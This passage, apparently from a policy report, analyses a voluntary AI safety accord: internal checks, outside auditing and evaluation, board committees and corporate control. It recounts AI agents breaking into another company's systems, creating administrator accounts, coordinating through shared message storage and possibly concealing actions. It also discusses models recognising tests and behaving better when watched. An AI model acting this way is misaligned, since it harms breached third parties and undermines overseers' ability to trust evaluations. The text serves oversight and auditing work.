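However, the circumstances were unusual. OpenAI had spent two months explaining the Hugging Face break-in, which had already brought a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. Another incident would have been disastrous for the company, so caution was also in its interest. When the two employees sent their emails, months before the break-in, the schedule took priority. The accord is supposed to last through quieter periods, when a delay costs just as much and the danger looks more remote.

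### Commercial pressure and inside access

Critics object that everyone in these two layers works for the company whose product they might delay. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding at the time of the signing, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. An employee who recommends postponing a major model knows that the delay could lower that valuation. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That would spare the company pressure from public shareholders, but it would still have private investors to answer to.

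Competition affects the written rules too. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company substantially rewrote this policy in February 2026. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

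Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The argument is serious, but it means that an internal team must enforce rules that depend partly on what competitors do. Anthropic has also made commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The accord, an agreement among six rivals, was an obvious opportunity to satisfy that condition, but it did not do so because it contains no shared rule for when to stop.

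Defenders of internal checks reply that only insiders have the access and speed the work requires. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, which an outside auditor could not have done. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research later spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying the agents' behavior.

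The July record supports this reply only in part. Hugging Face, an outside company, disclosed the intrusion three days before an alarm led OpenAI to its own agents. OpenAI's employees had all the access they needed in late May and on 27 June, but they were slow because the information did not reach the right people and the default was to keep going.

Speed is a good reason for insiders to run the alarms and shut systems down, but a much weaker reason to leave releases entirely to them, since a release decision can usually wait a few days for a second opinion. OpenAI's new rules go furthest where speed matters most, letting a responder who gets a severe alert end a test without first persuading an executive. However, safety staff who want to stop a release still have to persuade the leadership.

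## Outside auditors and evaluators

In the third layer, each signatory promises to work with an independent "auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended, webindia123 reported. Auditors and evaluators do different jobs, and the word "or" means a company can choose between them.

### Auditing controls and testing models

An auditor starts with a claim the company makes about itself, such as that a monitor reads the reasoning of every agent in a cybersecurity test. The auditor can check this without giving the model any tasks. They ask for a list of last quarter's tests, pick some at random and look up whether the monitor was on. Then they follow a few alarms through the records to see who answered them, how quickly, and what that person decided.

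An evaluator first gives the model tasks, as the company's own testers do, and counts how often it does something dangerous or forbidden.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that AI companies need expertise in both auditing and evaluation, and that neither qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Desai has an interest in the matter as head of Schellman, which sells such assessments, but the July record supports the argument. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, an auditor could have found that nobody had switched on OpenAI's reasoning monitors for its cyber tests, and an evaluator could have found how persistently the main model looked for a way around an impossible task, but neither was likely to make the other's discovery.

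The accord's wording favors auditing because it refers to companies' controls. A company that hired only an evaluator could still claim to comply, since an evaluator who gets a model past its filters shows that those controls fail. But testing the model would not reveal that nobody responds to an alarm. The December commitments may have settled which kind of outsider companies must hire. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists a promise to hire an "external auditor" by 31 December and does not mention an evaluator as an alternative.

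Accountants also distinguish between whether a control is well designed and whether it operates as designed, and the accord calls for a check only of the second. An auditor who does only that check therefore has no duty to tell the company that a control is too weak.

### From the contract to the repair

An audit starts with a contract that specifies which models, controls and months it will cover. This scope can determine the result in advance. Desai describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favorable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

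*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends auditing the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. The paper names four kinds of risk that auditors should cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the model, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The accord's examples fall under the first two, so an auditor who worked only from the accord's list would have no reason to check how well a company protects its models from theft.

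Depending on the scope of the audit, the auditor may need access to the inside of the model, the training records and the minutes of safety decisions. Some of this is too sensitive to leave the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it on site to a few members of the audit team under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarize it. In September 2026, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo said that auditors need "access to people, primarily", and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none.

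The auditor then samples records and repeats some of the internal team's checks, including its staged tests of the alarms. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, because a company could otherwise choose tests it will pass.

Before the report is final, the company can correct factual errors but not change the conclusions. The board and executives receive the full version, and the public may get a summary. Conclusions about an AI company go out of date within weeks because the company keeps changing its models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that every finding come with the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A serious incident or a new release would trigger a new review.

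The company then repairs the faults, and the auditor repeats the tests that failed. A company has the most reason to pressure the auditor at this stage. Desai gives the example of a developer that disputes a serious security finding or pushes to narrow its scope. If the auditor gives in, the company will repair only part of the problem.

### Levels of assurance

Two honest auditors can reach the same favorable conclusion even if one accepted the company's documents and the other searched its servers. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell how much confidence a conclusion deserves.

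Level 1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for all frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. At Level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the whole company. The paper sets this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, including several of the signatories.

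At Level 4, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. Neither Level 3 nor Level 4 is technically or organizationally feasible yet, so even the best audit a signatory could buy in 2026 depends partly on the company's honesty.

The signatories did not commit to any level of audit, so a company can buy the least demanding one and keep its promise. Several of the paper's more than forty authors work for organizations that assess AI companies, such as METR, so they too would benefit if companies bought more thorough audits. But their central complaint, that the public cannot tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one, applies to the accord whatever their motives.

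### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation at OpenAI after the break-in is the most detailed public example of what outsiders get to see. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. One question, which OpenAI had asked for, was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behavior.

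The plan gave the investigators two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This was risky because a search for known signs misses unknown ones. The investigators had questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data and noted that it was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time, and ran a broader search. The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

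To check how complete the records were, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the records covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Any auditor can use this method, and it is much better than asking the company whether it has handed over everything.

Three people could not read that much in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt and the METR investigators did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out.

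They could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems. Their period ended on 13 July, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after that. The agreement also did not cover how the behavior had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, or whether its planned repairs would work.

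These exclusions limit what can be learned about the third layer from the investigation. The accord is concerned with whether a company's controls are working, which was outside METR's scope. The investigators learned a great deal about the agents, but what the public knows about OpenAI's controls still comes mainly from OpenAI. METR estimates that a full investigation, tracing the behavior to particular training runs and testing the planned repairs, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

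OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of their access and say whether the redactions hid anything important to their conclusions. They said the redactions did not, except where the report noted otherwise.

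A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for the access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The board can compel companies to hand over evidence, whereas METR depended on OpenAI's permission and had less than a month between the agreement and publication to negotiate for more access.

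### What 30,000 clean runs can show

Testing can put a number on a model's reliability, but the number is often less reassuring than it looks. Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of its runs, where a failure might be breaking into a computer it should leave alone. If the runs are independent, the probability that *n* runs in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An evaluator who has just seen *n* clean runs can ask how large *p* could be before such a streak became implausible. The usual cutoff is 5 percent:

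(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a result with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty.

The evaluator therefore needs about 30,000 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with this confidence. An evaluator who ran each of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym once and saw no break-ins could rule out only rates above about one in 300. If one failure occurs in 30,000 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about one in 6,300.

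Whether a failure rate of one in 10,000 is good enough depends on how much people use the model. If customers give it a million tasks a day, that rate means 100 failures a day. To show that there is no more than one a day, the evaluator would need about three million runs without a failure. At a hypothetical $10 a run, that would cost $30 million, and the company might replace the model before the evaluator finished.

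An auditor who checks the records of 100 randomly chosen alarms and finds that staff handled every one correctly can conclude that they mishandled no more than about 3 percent of all alarms. That may be good enough for routine alarms, but a company may get only one alarm like the one OpenAI's staff dismissed on 27 June, and a random sample would probably miss it. Auditors should read the most severe cases in full and sample the rest.

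All of this assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Running 30 tasks a thousand times each also produces 30,000 runs, but the evaluator learns about only 30 situations. The July attack shows how much the conditions matter. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched attacked Hugging Face, so the failure was not rare. But an evaluator who ran the same agents one at a time might never have seen such an attack, because it grew out of a message board that many agents shared.

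The inference is weaker still if the model can recognize tests. Suppose it recognizes 90 percent of them and always behaves well in those. Only the other 10 percent are evidence of how it acts when it believes the situation is real. The evaluator's 30,000 clean runs then count as 3,000, and the bound on the failure rate in real use rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If the model recognizes every test, the clean runs provide no evidence about real use. Nobody knows how far to discount the result, because the true percentage for a given model is unknown.

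There is some evidence that models adjust to their audience. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. When the person seemed to work at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, and caution toward lab employees is much less serious than hiding a plan to break into a bank. It is more worrying that newer models no longer write in their reasoning that they have recognized the person, as older ones sometimes did. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

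Chiodo proposes observing models when they do not think anyone is looking, such as by sampling real use. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, and together their arguments favor having an auditor of controls as well as a tester of models. If no test can show that a model will behave, it matters more whether the controls detect misbehavior.

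### The rules for financial auditors

The obvious comparison is with the accountants who audit listed companies, who also once worked under looser rules. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from Enron in 2000 for consulting and other services than for the audit. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the auditors of larger listed companies to assess those companies' internal controls over financial reporting. This requirement is the closest legal parallel to the accord's third layer.

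| | Financial auditor under Sarbanes-Oxley | Auditor or evaluator under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Independent directors on the audit committee | Not specified |
| Other work for the same client | The act bars bookkeeping, the design of financial systems and several other services | No limits |
| Familiarity | The lead partner must step aside after five years, and there is a one-year wait before some moves into the client's top jobs | No limits |
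| Pressure on the auditor | It is illegal for directors and officers to mislead or coerce the auditor | No special rule |
| Publication | Investors can read the auditor's opinion | No duty to publish |
| Who checks the auditor | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them | Nobody |

Investors can sue financial auditors over a misleading opinion, while an AI evaluator who overlooks a dangerous flaw mainly risks embarrassment. More liability would make evaluators more careful, but it could also drive small nonprofits out of the field, since a single lawsuit could ruin them. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith auditing if the auditor follows established best practices, but that condition will mean little until somebody writes those practices down.

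The comparison is limited because accountants have had generations to agree on what a correct set of accounts looks like, and no such agreement exists for a safe model. The act also did not make financial audits reliable. In 2023 the oversight board's inspectors found that in nearly half of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support the opinion. But the public knows about that failure because the board inspects audits. The accord has no equivalent inspector, so nobody would be in a position to find out if half of its audits had the same problem.

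### Who could do the work

METR has the most experience working with several of the signatories. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In August METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It also disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But an evaluator that holds the secrets of several rival companies is an attractive target, and each client has to trust the evaluator's security almost as much as its own.

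Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, cites the accord and names three organizations the company works with. METR gets access like an employee's and will publish the results of its risk assessments. The other two are SecureBio, a nonprofit that specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI has also begun to embed outside evaluators, according to The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026).

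The Accenture arrangement is the largest of these. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. At $200 million a year, Anthropic's share alone would exceed everything METR raised in those six months. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it benefits when its clients trust the models. Anthropic's criteria require an evaluator to hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole is probably large enough to meet that test, but the unit that does the evaluating may find it harder.

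Audit and security firms are the natural candidates for checking controls, since they already do this for other software companies. One common service is the SOC 2 examination, in which an outside accounting firm reports on how a company protects its customers' data. Desai describes a new offering that combines SOC 2 with quarterly technical tests of AI agents, from the company AIUC and the AICPA, the accountants' professional body. Audit and security firms know how to collect evidence and follow up on faults, but few of their staff have trained a frontier model. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and audit firms compete for these people with the companies they audit.

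Governments can test models too. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Government testers have access to classified information and don't need the company's money. But their agreements cover models, so someone else would still have to examine whether the company responds to alarms and whether its safety staff have the power to stop a release. A company can also accept outside testing without signing the accord, as Microsoft did.

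Six companies looking for auditors at once will strain this supply. If four of them turn to METR, as they did in the pilot, any mistake in its methods will appear in all four assessments. If they turn to firms new to the field, they may choose on price. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor at A-LIGN warned that without rules, careless auditors will undercut those who do the work properly. A-LIGN would gain from rules that shut out cheap competitors, but the warning is plausible because a company that only needs to show it hired an auditor has little reason to pay for a thorough one.

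### Companies that hire their own judges

The most common objection to the third layer is that the company chooses and pays the auditor and can decline to renew the contract. Anthropic partly agrees. When it announced that it would pay Accenture, it said pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much it matters who pays the auditor. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and three other economists found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers then changed the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central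 fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories then cut their pollution. Judging an AI company is far harder than measuring smoke, so repeat measurements would catch less, but auditors could still be assigned at random and paid from a central fund.

The signatories could copy this without waiting for a law. If each paid $20 million a year, a tenth of what Anthropic expects to spend, a common fund would have $120 million a year. The fund could offer each company a list of three qualified auditors, let it strike out one, for example because that auditor also works for a rival, and then choose at random between the other two. An accreditation body would decide who counts as qualified. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" above that body, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw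 an auditor's accreditation.

Before the signing, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a shared industry organization to test advanced models before release, following a July essay by Demis Hassabis that used FINRA as its model, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Such an organization could also assign auditors. But the companies could end up controlling it together instead of controlling their auditors separately, so a majority of its members would need to come from outside the industry.

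Pooled money would not remove every kind of dependence, because evaluators that need a company's invitation would still have a reason to avoid offending it. METR took no fee from OpenAI in August, only free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. Even so, its investigators acknowledged that METR relies on good relations with AI companies. They knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and this affected some of their judgment calls about drafting and redactions, although they stood by their conclusions.

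SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that others attack evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which concern about AI risk is common. One criticism is that evaluators are too friendly to the companies, and the other is that they are too worried about AI. Accreditation by a body that neither side controls would help with both.

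Embedding evaluators inside a company makes the first problem worse. Amodei compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Chiodo predicted that evaluators who get a desk and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticize people who have become almost their friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Evaluators who visit for two days, however, see only what the company has prepared for them. Rotating the embedded evaluators every year or two would keep most of the access and limit the friendships, though newcomers would need training.

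The right to publish is the easiest of these protections to grant, and Anthropic has partly granted it. Amodei promised that evaluators could publish their findings and that the company would not redact a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Anthropic can still remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". One review provides a little evidence of how this works in practice. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it examined all five redactions and concluded that publishing the material would have hurt Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk. METR (2026) also made a small correction, noting that one passage labeled as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive.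 The review shows that an outsider can tell the public whether redacted material matters while the company keeps it secret.

It is harder for outside evaluators to secure access that the company cannot withdraw after a bad report. A contract could guarantee access for several years and require a public notice if either side ends it early. The accord does not require such a contract. Unless Congress passes one of the bills that would make outside tests compulsory, each company can decide whether to offer one.

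## Independent board committees

The auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's board of directors, the group that shareholders elect to supervise the executives. The board meets only a few times a year, so it gives detailed work to committees, often of three to five directors. For example, every large American listed company has an audit committee, which hires the outside accountant and can question them without the executives present.

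The accord's fourth layer is modeled on this arrangement. According to webindia123, the committee hears from both the auditors and the teams that run the controls. This direct line to the staff may be its most useful feature. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring before the July break-in would have had someone else to tell. But the accord does not require that the committee receive reports unedited, so an executive could still summarize them first.

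The committee must also "ensure" that the company fixes any problems, which suggests it can give orders, but the text does not specify any such power. Nor does the text give the committee the right to choose the auditor, hire its own experts, see a report before a release or delay that release. Under Delaware law, a board can delegate most of its powers to a committee by passing a resolution. Each company's resolution will therefore determine whether its committee can stop a release or only ask the company to stop it. The committees are due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

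### What "independent" means

The accord does not define "independent", but stock exchanges do. On Nasdaq, where Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Nvidia trade, directors are not independent if the company employed them in the past three years or paid them more than $120,000 in a year for anything besides board service. Large payments between the company and a director's employer also disqualify the director. The board must also decide that no other relationship would interfere with the director's judgment. Audit committee members cannot take any consulting fees from the company.

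These independence tests mainly check for ties to management. A director can pass them while owing the seat to the founder, holding a very large stake in the company and knowing nothing about AI.

SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a draft prospectus from June 2026, states that the board classified Donald Harrison as independent although he is a senior Google executive and Google does business with SpaceX. Payments between the two companies had stayed under the limit, which is $200,000 or 5 percent of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater. Alphabet's revenue was about $350 billion in 2024, so SpaceX could pay it more than $17 billion a year without Harrison failing this test. Google also competes with xAI. If Harrison joined SpaceX's committee under the accord, an executive of one signatory would read confidential audits of another signatory's models.

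Nasdaq also relaxes its rules for a "controlled company", in which one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors, though its audit committee must still be independent. SpaceX and Anthropic describe themselves as controlled companies. SpaceX nevertheless counted five of its eight directors as independent, enough to fill an independent committee.

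### Who controls the votes

Whether a committee can resist a chief executive depends largely on who can replace its members.

| Signatory | Largest block of votes | Who can replace most of the board | Can the chief executive do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The seven co-founders, 50.1 percent on most matters once the company lists its shares | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No |
| Google (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, slightly over half between them | Page and Brin, if they agree | No |
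| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, about 60 percent | Zuckerberg | Yes |
| Nvidia | No controlling holder; Jensen Huang has under 4 percent | Ordinary shareholders | No |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | The foundation | No |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk, 82.4 percent after its share offering | Musk | Yes |

Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Musk get their power from special shares with ten votes each. Zuckerberg owns only about 13 percent of Meta, according to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). Such shares can protect a patient founder from investors who want quick profits. In *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, Tian (2026) credits Alphabet's founders with using them to fund decade-long bets that succeeded, but notes that elsewhere they have entrenched failure. A founder could use the same protection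 to delay a dangerous model at great expense, but the decision would be the founder's even if the committee disagreed.

Sundar Pichai, who signed for Google, has no such protection. Alphabet's board could overrule or dismiss him, as long as Page and Brin did not object.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest powers on paper. It can veto safety-related decisions and belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, the committee can halt a model's release. However, nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that Sam Altman had selected the current board.

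Anthropic divides power between a trust and its founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. A single special share, owned jointly by the founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share disappears once the number of founders in the arrangement has been below three for 90 days.

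Four of the five seats on Anthropic's trust were filled in October. The trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Dario Amodei could not overrule the trust alone, so a committee at Anthropic has more protection than one at Meta or SpaceX.

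### An adverse audit before a release

A hypothetical Delaware company has nine directors, three of whom sit on the independent committee. The founder is the chief executive and holds 60 percent of the shareholder votes. Ten days before a major release, the auditor reports that staff ignored a fifth of the severe alarms during the new model's tests.

The committee can question the auditor and the internal team that day and ask management for a repair plan. Under the accord, the founder could promise to finish the repairs a month after the release, because the committee must ensure that the company fixes the problem, but not that it does so before customers get the model.

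The committee wants to delay the release. If the board gave it the power to do so, it can. Otherwise it must take the matter to the full board, where its three members need two more votes.

The founder can persuade a majority of the board to change the committee's membership or withdraw its powers. If the board sides with the committee, the founder can replace the board. Delaware law lets shareholders with a majority of the votes remove directors without giving a reason if those directors stand for election every year. Unless the company's charter forbids it, the founder can do this by written consent, without a meeting. The release could then go ahead on schedule with a new committee in place.

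The directors can still resign. If a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about how it operates, the company must describe the disagreement in a public filing within four business days and attach any letter from the director about it. But if the founder removes the director first, without citing a cause, the company only has to report the departure. A worried director therefore has a reason to resign early, even though that means giving up their vote on the committee.

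A founder would probably hesitate to dismiss three directors just before a release, since that would alarm employees and customers. More likely, the directors would accept a promise of later repairs because they know the founder can replace them.

Zuckerberg and Musk are in the founder's position. Musk's position is even stronger, because only holders of SpaceX's ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he was due to own 91.6 percent of those shares. Boards can usually dismiss the chief executive, and Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called the clause "not common", according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. At Nvidia, by contrast, the committee could try to persuade the board to replace Huang, who could not outvote the other shareholders.

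Formal power is not always enough. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, Gioino wrote, and the board reinstated him. The directors most concerned about safety lost their seats. A committee that only postponed a model would provoke less anger, but it would still need some staff support.

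Mark Zuckerberg, the accord's main author, could have given its board committees better protection by copying the terms of one that Meta already has. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission required the company, then called Facebook, to create an independent privacy committee as part of a settlement. A separate group of independent directors nominates its members, only a supermajority can remove them, and an outside assessor reports to the committee.

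### The duty to oversee serious risks

Delaware law gives the fourth layer some force that the accord does not. In 1996 a Delaware court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. The case involved Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The state's supreme court later said that directors breach their oversight duty if they make no real effort to create such a system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the problems it reveals. Carelessness is not a breach, and judges dismiss most suits that claim one.

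The successful cases mostly involve risks central to the company's business. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria in 2015, and three people died. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit proceed, and the case settled for $60 million. Boeing's directors lost a similar ruling in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The court found that the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

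Two signatories have faced such claims. Meta's shareholders sought about $8 billion from current and former directors and officers over failures to protect users' privacy. The defendants settled on the second day of the trial, in July 2025. Also in 2025, Alphabet settled a suit over its antitrust troubles by agreeing to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance.

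In future suits, a committee under the accord would make it harder to prove that directors made no effort at oversight, because its regular meetings and minutes would show some effort. But if directors ignored an adverse audit, the committee would make that breach easier to prove. Shareholders with a proper purpose can demand to see certain board minutes and papers, which could include a report to the committee.

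Delaware courts apply the duty mainly to violations of law, and in 2009 one refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for missing the risks of subprime mortgages. Breaking a voluntary promise such as the accord is not in itself a violation of law. Unauthorized access to a computer can be a crime, but the law is unsettled on how far a company is responsible for a break-in that its AI agent carried out without being asked.

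The threat of liability might make a Delaware company's committee take an audit seriously, but that threat is much weaker at SpaceX, which moved to Texas in 2024. Alphabet, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, as Meta was at the time of its settlement. A 2025 Texas law generally requires shareholders who sue a listed company's directors to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. SpaceX's proposed bylaws also let shareholders sue on the company's behalf only if they own at least 3 percent of it, according to the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). Such a stake would cost about $52 billion at the valuation expected before the share offering, according to TechCrunch's *Forget 'TechnoKing'* (2026). Most disputes would go to a new Texas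 business court or to arbitration. A law professor named Lipton told TechCrunch that "there isn't going to be a lawsuit" in most cases.

### Shareholders and the public

Defenders of the fourth layer argue that a committee makes warnings harder to ignore. The Blue Bell and Boeing cases support this argument, since neither board had a regular way to hear about its company's most serious danger. Once an adverse report is in the minutes, directors cannot easily claim that nobody told them.

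Critics reply that directors serve shareholders, and that much of the harm from an AI model could fall on other people. Under the OECD's principles of corporate governance, a board is chiefly responsible for monitoring managers' performance and achieving an adequate return for shareholders. For example, delaying a model might cost a company $2 billion, while releasing it now might carry a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would cost the company $100 billion and everyone else $500 billion. The company's expected loss from releasing the model is $1 billion, which is less than the cost of delay, so it does better by releasing now. But the expected loss to everyone else is $5 billion, which brings the total to $6 billion and makes delay the better choice overall.

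Most large shareholders also own shares in other companies, which such a disaster would damage. In a suit against Zuckerberg and Meta's other directors, a shareholder argued similarly in 2024 that Meta's pursuit of profit harmed investors' other holdings. A Delaware court dismissed the suit because directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company.

The critics' objection is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are public benefit corporations. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this legal form lets directors pursue a stated mission and the interests of people the company affects, along with shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general goes further by requiring its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions. But members of the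 public cannot sue either board for neglecting their interests, so enforcement depends on shareholders and, for OpenAI, the attorneys general.

The objection is also weaker when a model is breaking the law. Directors may not knowingly let a company break the law because it is profitable, so if an audit found continuing illegal break-ins, even the most shareholder-minded committee would have little choice but to stop them. Courts give directors wide discretion over a release that is dangerous but legal. Directors may delay it at great cost if they believe the delay serves the company in the long run, but their duty to shareholders will rarely force them to.

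## The federal task force and its deadlines

On the day of the signing, Trump said he would soon name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and chose Jay Clayton to lead it. As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, during Trump's first term.

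Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. The president can tell his own officials to study a subject and meet companies about it, but only a law can give them the power to fine a company or demand its records. The task force therefore has to rely mostly on requests to follow up on the voluntary accord.

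### Who belongs to it

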